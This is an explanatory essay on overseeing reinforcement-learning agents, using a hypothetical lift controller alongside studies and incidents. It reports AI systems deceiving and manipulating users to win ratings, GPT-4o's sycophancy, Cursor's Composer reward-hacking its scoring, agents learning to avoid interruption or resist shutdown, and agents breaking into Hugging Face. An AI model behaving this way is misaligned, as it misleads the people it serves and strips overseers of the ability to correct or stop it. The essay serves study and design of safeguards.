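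Researchers disagree somewhat about how to fix this. *From Storage to Experience* favours general rules, because an agent that imitates a record too closely can go wrong when the circumstances change slightly. Wang and colleagues accept that rules are useful but would not store them. Their design keeps the records, writes new guidance for a task when that seems likely to help, and discards the guidance afterwards. It had the highest success rate of the four memory designs in eight of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues concede that an error can still return through the records.

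### How far ahead and how many steps

An agent's actions depend on how much of the past it remembers and how much weight the discount factor γ gives to future rewards. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. This horizon is a rough scale rather than a cut-off, since a reward 100 steps ahead still has about 37 percent of its full weight. The Amsterdam agent's γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 decisions, or about 11 minutes at the average pace. With that value, a penalty half an hour away keeps about 6 percent of its weight. It would have kept about 58 percent if Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet had used 0.99.

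A long run also contains more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of a faultless run of n steps is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99.9 percent of steps would look nearly perfect in a test of single steps, but would complete only about 37 percent of 1,000-step runs without a failure.

In practice, an agent's steps are seldom independent. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm would finish about 90 percent of those runs without a lasting error, while one that saves an error in its notes may repeat it at every later step. The calculation therefore illustrates the risk of long runs but does not predict how any particular agent will perform.

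METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR also estimates an 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, which is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon introduced above. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user, tdo (2025), relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

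If GPT-5 had the same small risk of failing in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about 44 minutes, roughly a third of its 50 percent horizon. The actual gap is wider, probably in part because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some quite short ones.

Those figures date from 2025. METR (2026) has since re-estimated many models on a larger set of tasks, and the results mostly fall within the earlier margins of error. Newer models score far higher, but their estimates are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the test having few very long tasks and to METR often having to guess how long a person would need for them.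 The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio between the two figures means little because the models differ.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are another source of uncertainty. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in them, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons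 by a factor of 2.3 either way, but finds that the rate at which horizons double hardly changes. In the November METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that measurement was becoming more difficult.

Naam argues that these tests greatly overstate what agents manage in real work. Using data the companies released about their internal use, he estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the particular work may be up to ten times faster, but the gap Naam finds is more than tenfold. A benchmark figure would therefore be rather weak grounds for a deployer to leave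 an agent unsupervised for four hours.

### A wait made of reasonable decisions

A run can also end badly when no step in it looks like an error. Suppose the tower's controller can reassign its lifts at every new call, and calls come about every 33 seconds, as they did in Amsterdam. The patient who waits half an hour on floor 34 waits through about 54 decisions. Each time, several people in the lobby also want a lift, and sending it to them delays the patient by half a minute but saves each of them half a minute. An engineer shown any one of these decisions might well approve it, and so might a caretaker asked to confirm them one at a time.

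The trouble is easy to miss if the observations leave out how long each caller has waited. The Amsterdam agent's 28 numbers omit this, although in that system a lift keeps a call once the agent has assigned it. In the tower, the last of the 54 decisions could look the same as the first. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risk of reinforcement learning comes more from how designers specify the task than from single outputs. They include the choice of horizon and the pruning of information among the sources of that risk.

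The patient's lawyers could review all 54 decisions without finding a bad one. They would have a better case if they asked why the developer gave the controller no measure of how long a patient had been waiting, and why nobody had tested how long one person's wait could become.

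## Learning from feedback after release

A test of the longest wait is most useful if the controller does not change afterwards. If it learns in use, each day's journeys alter its policy, and the next long wait may come from a policy that nobody has tested.

### One update, step by step

Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing code, has published an unusually plain account of how a policy learns from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

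$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a quarter.

Suppose the model had just one parameter, θ, and showed a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). With θ at 0, that probability is 50 percent. The model shows a suggestion, the programmer rejects it, and the reward is −0.25. The learning algorithm multiplies this reward by the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability, which is 0.5 here, and by a step size, say 1. It adds the result to θ, which becomes −0.125. In the same situation, the model would now show a suggestion with a probability of 47 percent. Had the programmer accepted, the probability would have been 59 percent.

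A real model has a great many parameters, but the rule is the same:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the average reward J. The right side is an average over situations s and actions a, which the algorithm can estimate from what users did. This works only if the current policy chose the actions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, according to Jain, this cycle took one and a half to two hours, for a model that handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

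A lift controller would learn more slowly than a tool that makes suggestions to programmers. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion at once, but the reward for one dispatch arrives over several minutes, mixed with the results of other dispatches.

### The cost of trying things out

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never correct its underestimate of another action. To learn, it has to explore by sometimes taking an action that does not look best. If the tower's controller makes 5,000 dispatches a day and 1 percent of them are exploratory, it runs 50 experiments a day on passengers, probably without their knowledge. Most would delay somebody by a few seconds, but one could involve the patient on floor 34.

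Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. They studied an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. The player has to decide which arm to pull next on the evidence of earlier pulls. They thought a clinical trial a worthier setting, with treatments of unknown value and a long line of patients. The regret after n choices is the expected amount lost by not having chosen the best arm every time:

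$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[S_n]$$

Here μ* is the average payment from the best arm and S<sub>n</sub> is the total the player has received. Lai and Robbins considered rules that keep regret low whatever the true rates are. This excludes a player who always pulls the first arm, who loses nothing if that arm happens to be the best and goes on losing for ever if it isn't. For every rule that remains, they showed that

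$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{R_n}{\log n} \ge \sum_{j:\,\mu_j < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_j}{I(\theta_j, \theta^*)}$$

The quantity I measures how easily data can distinguish arm j from the best arm. In the long run, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, so it never stops growing, though it can grow very slowly.

Suppose the controller has two methods of assigning lifts. One brings a lift within a minute 80 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, but the controller does not know which is which. The formula implies that a good learning rule would use the worse method about 510 times in the first year and only about 25 more times in the second. These figures are rough, because the theorem describes very long runs. A controller that used the worse method for a fixed 1 percent of dispatches would use it 18,250 times every year.

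However, the theorem assumes that the rates never change and that one choice does not affect the next. Tenants change, and the worse method may become the better one. A controller that had almost stopped exploring would take a long time to notice, so a fixed rate of exploration can make sense. Somebody still has to choose that rate, and can also limit the experiments to quiet hours or to choices that delay nobody by more than a minute.

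Developers can also train a policy entirely on past records, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues expect companies to start with this approach because it carries less risk. But the agent can't test alternatives that are missing from the records, and the records may no longer match current conditions.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, all of which would occur in the tower.

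In control feedback, a system's observations guide its actions, and those actions affect its later observations. For example, when someone presses a button on floor 34, the controller sends a lift, and the lift's new position becomes part of the next observation. The rule for choosing a lift stays the same, so a controller that no longer learns has this kind of feedback too.

Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself. During the conference, parking idle lifts on floor 34 earns a high reward, so the learning algorithm makes parking there more likely. Exploration is also part of behavioural feedback because it produces the results the algorithm learns from.

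In exogenous feedback, the world around the agent changes in response to the policy. People on floor 33 might notice that a lift is always waiting one floor up and start walking up to catch it, or the building's manager might book more conferences on floor 34 because guests there never complain. Either way, the controller receives more calls from floor 34 and parks more lifts there, responding to demand it helped to create. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of video makers who turn to outrage and conspiracy because a recommender favours whatever grabs attention.

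Freezing the policy stops behavioural feedback but not exogenous feedback. People can also adapt to a fixed controller, and its developer may have to retrain it as a result.

### Changing the people who supply the reward

An agent that depends on people for its reward can increase that reward by serving them well, by changing what they want, or by driving away those who are hard to serve.

The Amsterdam weights show how this could happen with lifts. The agent gains a total of 4 points for each passenger who boards and arrives, and loses a tenth of a point for every second that passenger spends waiting or riding. If energy use and discounting are ignored, anyone whose trip takes more than 40 seconds, including the wait, lowers the return, and the agent would score higher if that person took the stairs. The simulated passengers followed a recording of button presses, so bad service presumably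 could not put them off, but real tenants on floor 34 might well stop calling the lift.

A short planning horizon looks like a safeguard because tenants take days or weeks to change their habits, and the Amsterdam discount factor gives almost no weight to anything beyond an hour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such short-sightedness can be relied on. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They do not regard this as always bad, since a working collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

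In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions. "Defect" raised the present reward by half a point compared with "cooperate", but lowered the next reward by one point. The discount factor was 0, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but the outer loop favoured those whose earlier actions had made their present situation easier.

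Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the good situations that earlier cooperation had produced.

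They also built a simple simulation of a news service. Showing a reader an article increased that type of reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately, but readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Because the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, they showed only that a change in the training method increased it. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop produced more drift only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

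Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

A lift company could recreate the outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it runs controllers in twenty towers and every month copies those with the shortest average waits to the other towers. If some of those averages are short because tenants on the upper floors have given up on the lift, the company spreads the policy that discouraged them. An expert who examined only the reward and the discount factor would find nothing wrong with either.

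### Training on users' approval

Language models raise the problem more directly, because a model can talk to the person who rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention earlier studies that found incentives for recommenders to influence users, and others that found that language models tend to agree with whatever a user believes. Their own experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings over several rounds.

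In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, simulated therapy patients wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies.

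Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of the patients reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these patients from details of their background and gave bad advice only to them, while treating the others properly. An average over all patients would barely have shown the change.

The researchers' remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety data did little to make the therapy model safer, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When a model trained on the therapy setting wrote out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice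 and usually justified the advice as being for the patient's own good.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none for the therapy model trained with patients of whom 2 percent were susceptible. To find the problem, a tester would need conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

The main weakness of this evidence is that all the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of harmful replies, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiments therefore indicate what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Some support comes from a study that Williams and colleagues cite, in which Wen and others (2024) found that models trained on human ratings could mislead real evaluators about factual and coding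 questions. The harm did not depend on long-range planning. It appeared in conversations of one or two turns, and attempts to train over as many as ten turns did not significantly increase it, apparently because the training was unstable.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

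The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, including fresher data and the handling of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably contributed, but the published account does not isolate their effect.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, although users' approval is a poor test of a model that has learned to please people. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

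OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement on the same update, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce advice that people soon regret. But training a model for long-term satisfaction also rewards it for gradually changing what satisfies its users, which is the incentive that Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden.

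### Cursor's Composer

Cursor now uses the method it developed for Tab on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the parameters, runs a set of tests and releases the result if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

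Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

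Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object when it isn't. This seems right for a failed edit, which a programmer is likely to notice. The argument is less convincing where the user cannot see the failure or welcomes the harmful reply, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

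### Which systems keep learning

| System | How it learned from users | Date of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours | September 2025 |
| Cursor Composer | a new version as often as every five hours | March 2026 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | five major updates in about a year | May 2025 |

Both Cursor models learn while in use, but in short steps, because each version stays fixed until the next replaces it. GPT-4o was also a series of fixed versions, retrained at intervals, partly on users' ratings. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier example of the same approach, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which collected users' reactions for eventual updates.

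Jain wrote in 2025 that most language model providers other than Cursor released a new model only every few months. Cursor benefits from looking unusual, but OpenAI's account is consistent with the claim. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues thought that developers could retrain large models at most once a day, so the interval has shortened considerably. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether a particular user's behaviour goes into training. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk about Cursor, describes agent use as the central source of feedback for training but cautions that this does not mean every interaction is used.

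### Control over a changing policy

Frequent updates shorten the time available for checking. Cursor tests each version before release, but the whole cycle takes about five hours, so most of the checking has to be automatic. OpenAI had expert testers as well and still released the wrong version. A lift controller that changed its parameters after every journey would leave no time for testing. An inspector who approved it on Monday would be approving a method of learning, because the policy could be quite different by Friday. Product liability law then needs a rule for defects that arise after the sale.

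The developer could limit what the controller may learn, or have it go back to a saved version whenever the longest wait passes a threshold. Gilbert and colleagues also propose Reward Reports, documents that developers revise as the system changes.

Users help shape the policy, usually without knowing it. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the recommender learns to offer nothing else. In the tower, thousands of people supply the button presses, and none of them could foresee a half-hour wait on floor 34. The developer and the owner are better placed to prevent such a wait, because they can see the combined effect of the presses and can stop the learning.

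Restoring an earlier version of a system may not undo the effects of the later one. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day, but it could not take back the advice the newer version had already given users. If the tower's owner restored last month's controller, tenants who had started using the stairs might keep using them, and the old policy would start learning again from a building that other versions had changed.

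## Limiting, interrupting and overruling the agent

How much control people have over an agent depends on when each control takes effect. Constraints and permissions limit the agent before it acts. During a run, a person can approve or refuse a proposed action, or interrupt the agent. Afterwards, the deployer can roll back, which means returning the agent or its surroundings to a saved earlier condition. Restoring last month's controller, however, does not help a patient who has already waited half an hour.

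Some of an agent's actions cannot be reversed. A caretaker can send a badly parked lift down to the lobby, an engineer can recover a deleted file if somebody kept a copy, and a bank may be able to recall a payment for a short time. But nobody can give an executive back a missed meeting, heal a patient's injury by reloading software, or make people forget a secret that an agent has published. Irreversible actions call for controls that work earlier, so it would help to sort an agent's actions by whether anyone could reverse them. This is difficult because the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Sending a lift to the lobby is usually easy to reverse, but the delay could be fatal if somebody on floor 34 has stopped breathing.

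### A cap on long waits

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book of that name by Eitan Altman, adds a cost and a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

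Here J<sub>r</sub> is the expected return of policy π, J<sub>c</sub> is its expected cost and d is the limit. For the tower, suppose the cost is the share of passengers who wait more than 300 seconds, and the limit is 0.1 percent. Policy A meets the limit because everybody waits 40 seconds. Policy B has a lower mean wait of 37.8 seconds, but it exceeds the limit because 1 percent of passengers wait more than 300 seconds.

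A learning algorithm usually enforces the limit by turning it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

If the return is the negative of the mean wait, Policy A scores −40 + 0.001λ and Policy B scores −37.8 − 0.009λ. Policy A scores higher when 0.01λ exceeds 2.2, or when λ exceeds 220. Policy B saves the passengers 2,200 seconds in total by stranding ten of them, so Policy A is better only if stranding one person counts as more than 220 seconds of extra waiting.

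The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the cap and lowers it when the policy is below the cap. The main advantage over a penalty set by hand is that the designer can state the limit people care about without having to guess λ.

However, the algorithm finds λ by exceeding the limit. Suppose λ starts at zero and the algorithm adds 1,000 times the excess to it every morning. Under Policy B the excess is 0.009, so λ rises by 9 a morning and takes 25 mornings to pass 220. By then the controller has stranded 250 people, which would matter in a working building but not in a simulation.

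The cap also applies only to an average. Once the controller has switched to Policy A, λ falls by 1 each morning until it drops below 220, and the controller then returns to Policy B for a day. In the long run it follows B on about one morning in ten. The algorithm is working correctly, because a policy that picks B at random one morning in ten keeps the average share of long waits at exactly 0.1 percent and has a mean wait of 39.78 seconds, which makes it better than A by the terms of the problem. And the cost counts a wait of 301 seconds the same as a wait of an hour. A designer who wants to promise something to each passenger needs a rule about individual actions.

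### Shields and permissions

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a logical component that monitors the environment and prevents the agent from taking actions that break formally defined safety constraints. It also blocks unsafe exploratory actions, so the agent can keep learning while the shield is in place.

To build a shield, an engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out which situations allow the system to keep to the rule indefinitely. The shield lets through only actions that keep the system in those situations, so it sometimes has to intervene well before anything has gone wrong.

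For example, suppose the rule is that no call may wait longer than 300 seconds. A call on floor 34 has been waiting for 240 seconds, and the only free lift is 45 seconds away. The policy selects a job in the lobby that would take 40 seconds and leave the lift 45 seconds from floor 34, so it would arrive 325 seconds after the call. The shield blocks this and sends the lift straight to floor 34, where it arrives 285 seconds after the call.

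*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method, notes that a shield depends on the rule, the model and the system's inputs and outputs, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. This is useful for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because an inspector could approve a shield that stays the same while the policy changes. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning, perhaps because the agents spent less time on disastrous actions.

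The main drawback, as the paper concedes, is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The paper argues that this is unavoidable if the allowed actions depend on the situation. In the tower, the model might include the assumption that any lift sent to floor 34 has room for another passenger. If the lift arrives full, the shield has kept its rule as written, but the patient is still waiting. There may also be more calls than the lifts can answer in 300 seconds. No action can then keep the rule, so the engineers must have decided beforehand which calls come first.

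Shielding seems to be at an early stage of practical use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* describes it as a widely studied theoretical approach and aims to make it easier to apply. As far as the paper reports, TEMPEST is the only available tool that constructs shields for environments with an element of chance, which would include practically any building with people in it.

Shielding a language-model agent in this way would require a model of the open internet, which nobody has. Deployers can instead restrict the agent's permissions, such as which files it may read and which accounts it may use. Permissions are cruder than shields, but they don't require anyone to predict where an action will lead. An agent without access to a payment system can't easily buy anything, whatever action its policy selects. The tower's owner could let the controller dispatch lifts but give it no connection to the door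 locks or the fire controls. That restriction would not have saved the patient, because the controller would still have had permission for every dispatch that left floor 34 waiting.

### What an agent learns from an interruption

A person who sees something going wrong can interrupt the agent. If the agent learns while in use, the interruption also becomes part of the experience it learns from.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. When it rains, a person stops the robot and takes it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward from going outside, so the robot may learn to stay in even on dry days, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn to behave as though they will never be interrupted, and so have no reason to avoid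 interruption.

Whether an agent does this depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and a close relative, Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, which for Q-learning is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and for Sarsa is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

In both formulas, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action actually taken there. During an interruption, a person imposes a′.

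Suppose parking a lift in the lobby is worth 6 to the tower's controller. Parking it on floor 34 is worth 10 if the controller makes the next move itself, but 2 if the caretaker overrides it and sends the lift back down. This week a removal firm is using the building, and the caretaker does this three times out of five. Leaving out immediate rewards and discounting, Sarsa values floor 34 at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. That is less than 6, so the controller stops parking there, and it may be slow to detect that the removal firm has left. Q-learning values floor 34 at 10 regardless of the overrides.

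Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. Their proofs concern the long run and depend on several conditions. The agent must keep exploring, and some interruptions must fail so that it can learn what would have happened without them. The chance of failure may shrink towards zero, but not too fast. Even occasional failures are a practical problem for a stop button in a building. Interruptions must also work by replacing the agent's chosen action. If the caretaker instead cut the power to the lift, Q-learning would treat the stalled lift as an ordinary consequence of going to floor 34.

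Not every modern system shares Q-learning's immunity to bias from interruptions. The method Cursor described for its Tab model is closer to Sarsa in this respect, because it learns from actions that the current policy chose. An interruption does not change an agent whose weights are frozen, but if the agent has memory, it may record the interruption and act differently next time.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes interrupt an agent because it is wrong. If the caretaker kept sending the lift down because parking on floor 34 was a bad idea, the controller should learn not to park there, but safe interruptibility is designed to prevent it from learning this from the interruptions.

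### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the opposite assumption, that an interruption carries information. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what U is.

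Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | none needed | 0 |
| Defer to an overseer who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an overseer who is wrong 40 percent of the time | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Defer to an overseer who tosses a coin | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |

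Deferring to the perfect overseer is worth 4 more than acting, because the overseer lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where π<sup>H</sup>(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. They prove that with a perfectly rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot does not need any instinct for obedience. The human's decision tells it something it did not know, and acting on better information is worth more.

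The coin-tossing overseer shows why the information matters. In a standard model with one decision-maker, the caretaker is part of the environment, so a press of the switch carries no more information than a power cut. The agent therefore gains nothing by deferring and may do better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Soares and others (2015), who tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown. At best, that made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

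### How far the result holds

Human error weakens the case for deferring to an overseer. In the table, having an overseer who is wrong 40 percent of the time is no better than having none. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, and the robot's action is more likely good than bad, deferring helps only if the overseer's error rate is lower than the robot's own. A robot that is 95 percent sure its action is good would therefore defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

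*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the related objection that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person communicates preferences and the robot uses them to estimate each action's value. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch enabled, and even that may not be enough. The paper also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which it concedes is unlikely in practice.

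Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. They say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Most parents would want the car to ignore the toddler's attempts to stop it. They also consider an overseer who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. With such an overseer, the agent still has an incentive to defer in a fair range of cases.

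This is a reasonable reply about toddlers, but it means that the robot's own estimates determine whether the switch works. An overconfident robot would overrule a competent adult for the same reason that the car overrules the child. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed examples in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of what people want removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. This seems to be the most serious of the criticisms, because people most need the switch when the agent's model is wrong. Carey suggests looking for designs in which shutdown depends only on some small part that engineers can verify.

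The incentive, Δ, also fades as the robot learns, and it reaches zero when the robot has no uncertainty left about the human's preferences. A robot that truly knows what people want arguably has less need of an off switch, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it could still choose something the human knows to be disastrous, because she may know some fact about the world that it does not.

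The game's simplicity causes other problems. It has one round, and the 2025 paper leaves repeated play for later work. The human in the game knows what the action is worth, whereas the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues approved of harmful replies and could not see that a booking had failed. The game also assumes that deferring does not reduce the robot's payoff. In the example, if asking reduced the payoff by more than 4, the robot would do better by acting alone, even with a perfect overseer.

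Few of today's agents resemble the robot in the game, because developers usually train an agent on a reward that it takes as given, so the result is best read as advice about design. It matters little for the tower, because the caretaker can turn the controller off at a switch that none of the controller's actions affect. Where a deployer can arrange such a switch, it is safer than relying on the agent's reasons for leaving a switch alone.

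### Human review at machine speed

Human oversight often fails because asking for approval takes too long. At the 5,000 dispatches a day assumed earlier for the tower, a caretaker who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need nearly 42 hours to approve a single day's dispatches. Every passenger would also wait half a minute longer.

In September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee took evidence on a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, warned that agents act so quickly and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The incident involved many agents,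 but a single fast agent can also be hard to keep up with. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do.

A monitor reduces the number of dispatches the caretaker has to review, but most of its alarms can be false. Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 daily dispatches would contribute to a dangerous wait, and that a monitor flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The caretaker gets about 55 alarms a day, which is manageable, but only about one in eleven is real. After a few weeks of false alarms, a busy person may well start approving everything. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also miss the same dangers. Outside checks are needed, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies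 plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a set of agents without human knowledge.

For the lifts, it would be better to supervise results than individual actions. An alarm that sounds when any call has waited four minutes would seldom go off, and it would catch a half-hour wait 26 minutes before it ended, even if all 54 decisions behind it looked reasonable. This works because a long wait builds up slowly, so it would not help with an agent that can delete a database in a second. For that agent, a deployer would do better to require approval for deletions and leave the rest unsupervised, which again means knowing in advance which actions are irreversible.

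### Stopping safely and rolling back

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If the caretaker cuts the power while a lift is between floors, the people inside are trapped. If the controller stops answering calls, everyone is in the patient's position. A safe stop would let each lift finish its journey and then hand control to something simpler, such as the hand-written formula that the Amsterdam controller was compared with. The fallback has to be ready beforehand, and somebody should test it from time to time.

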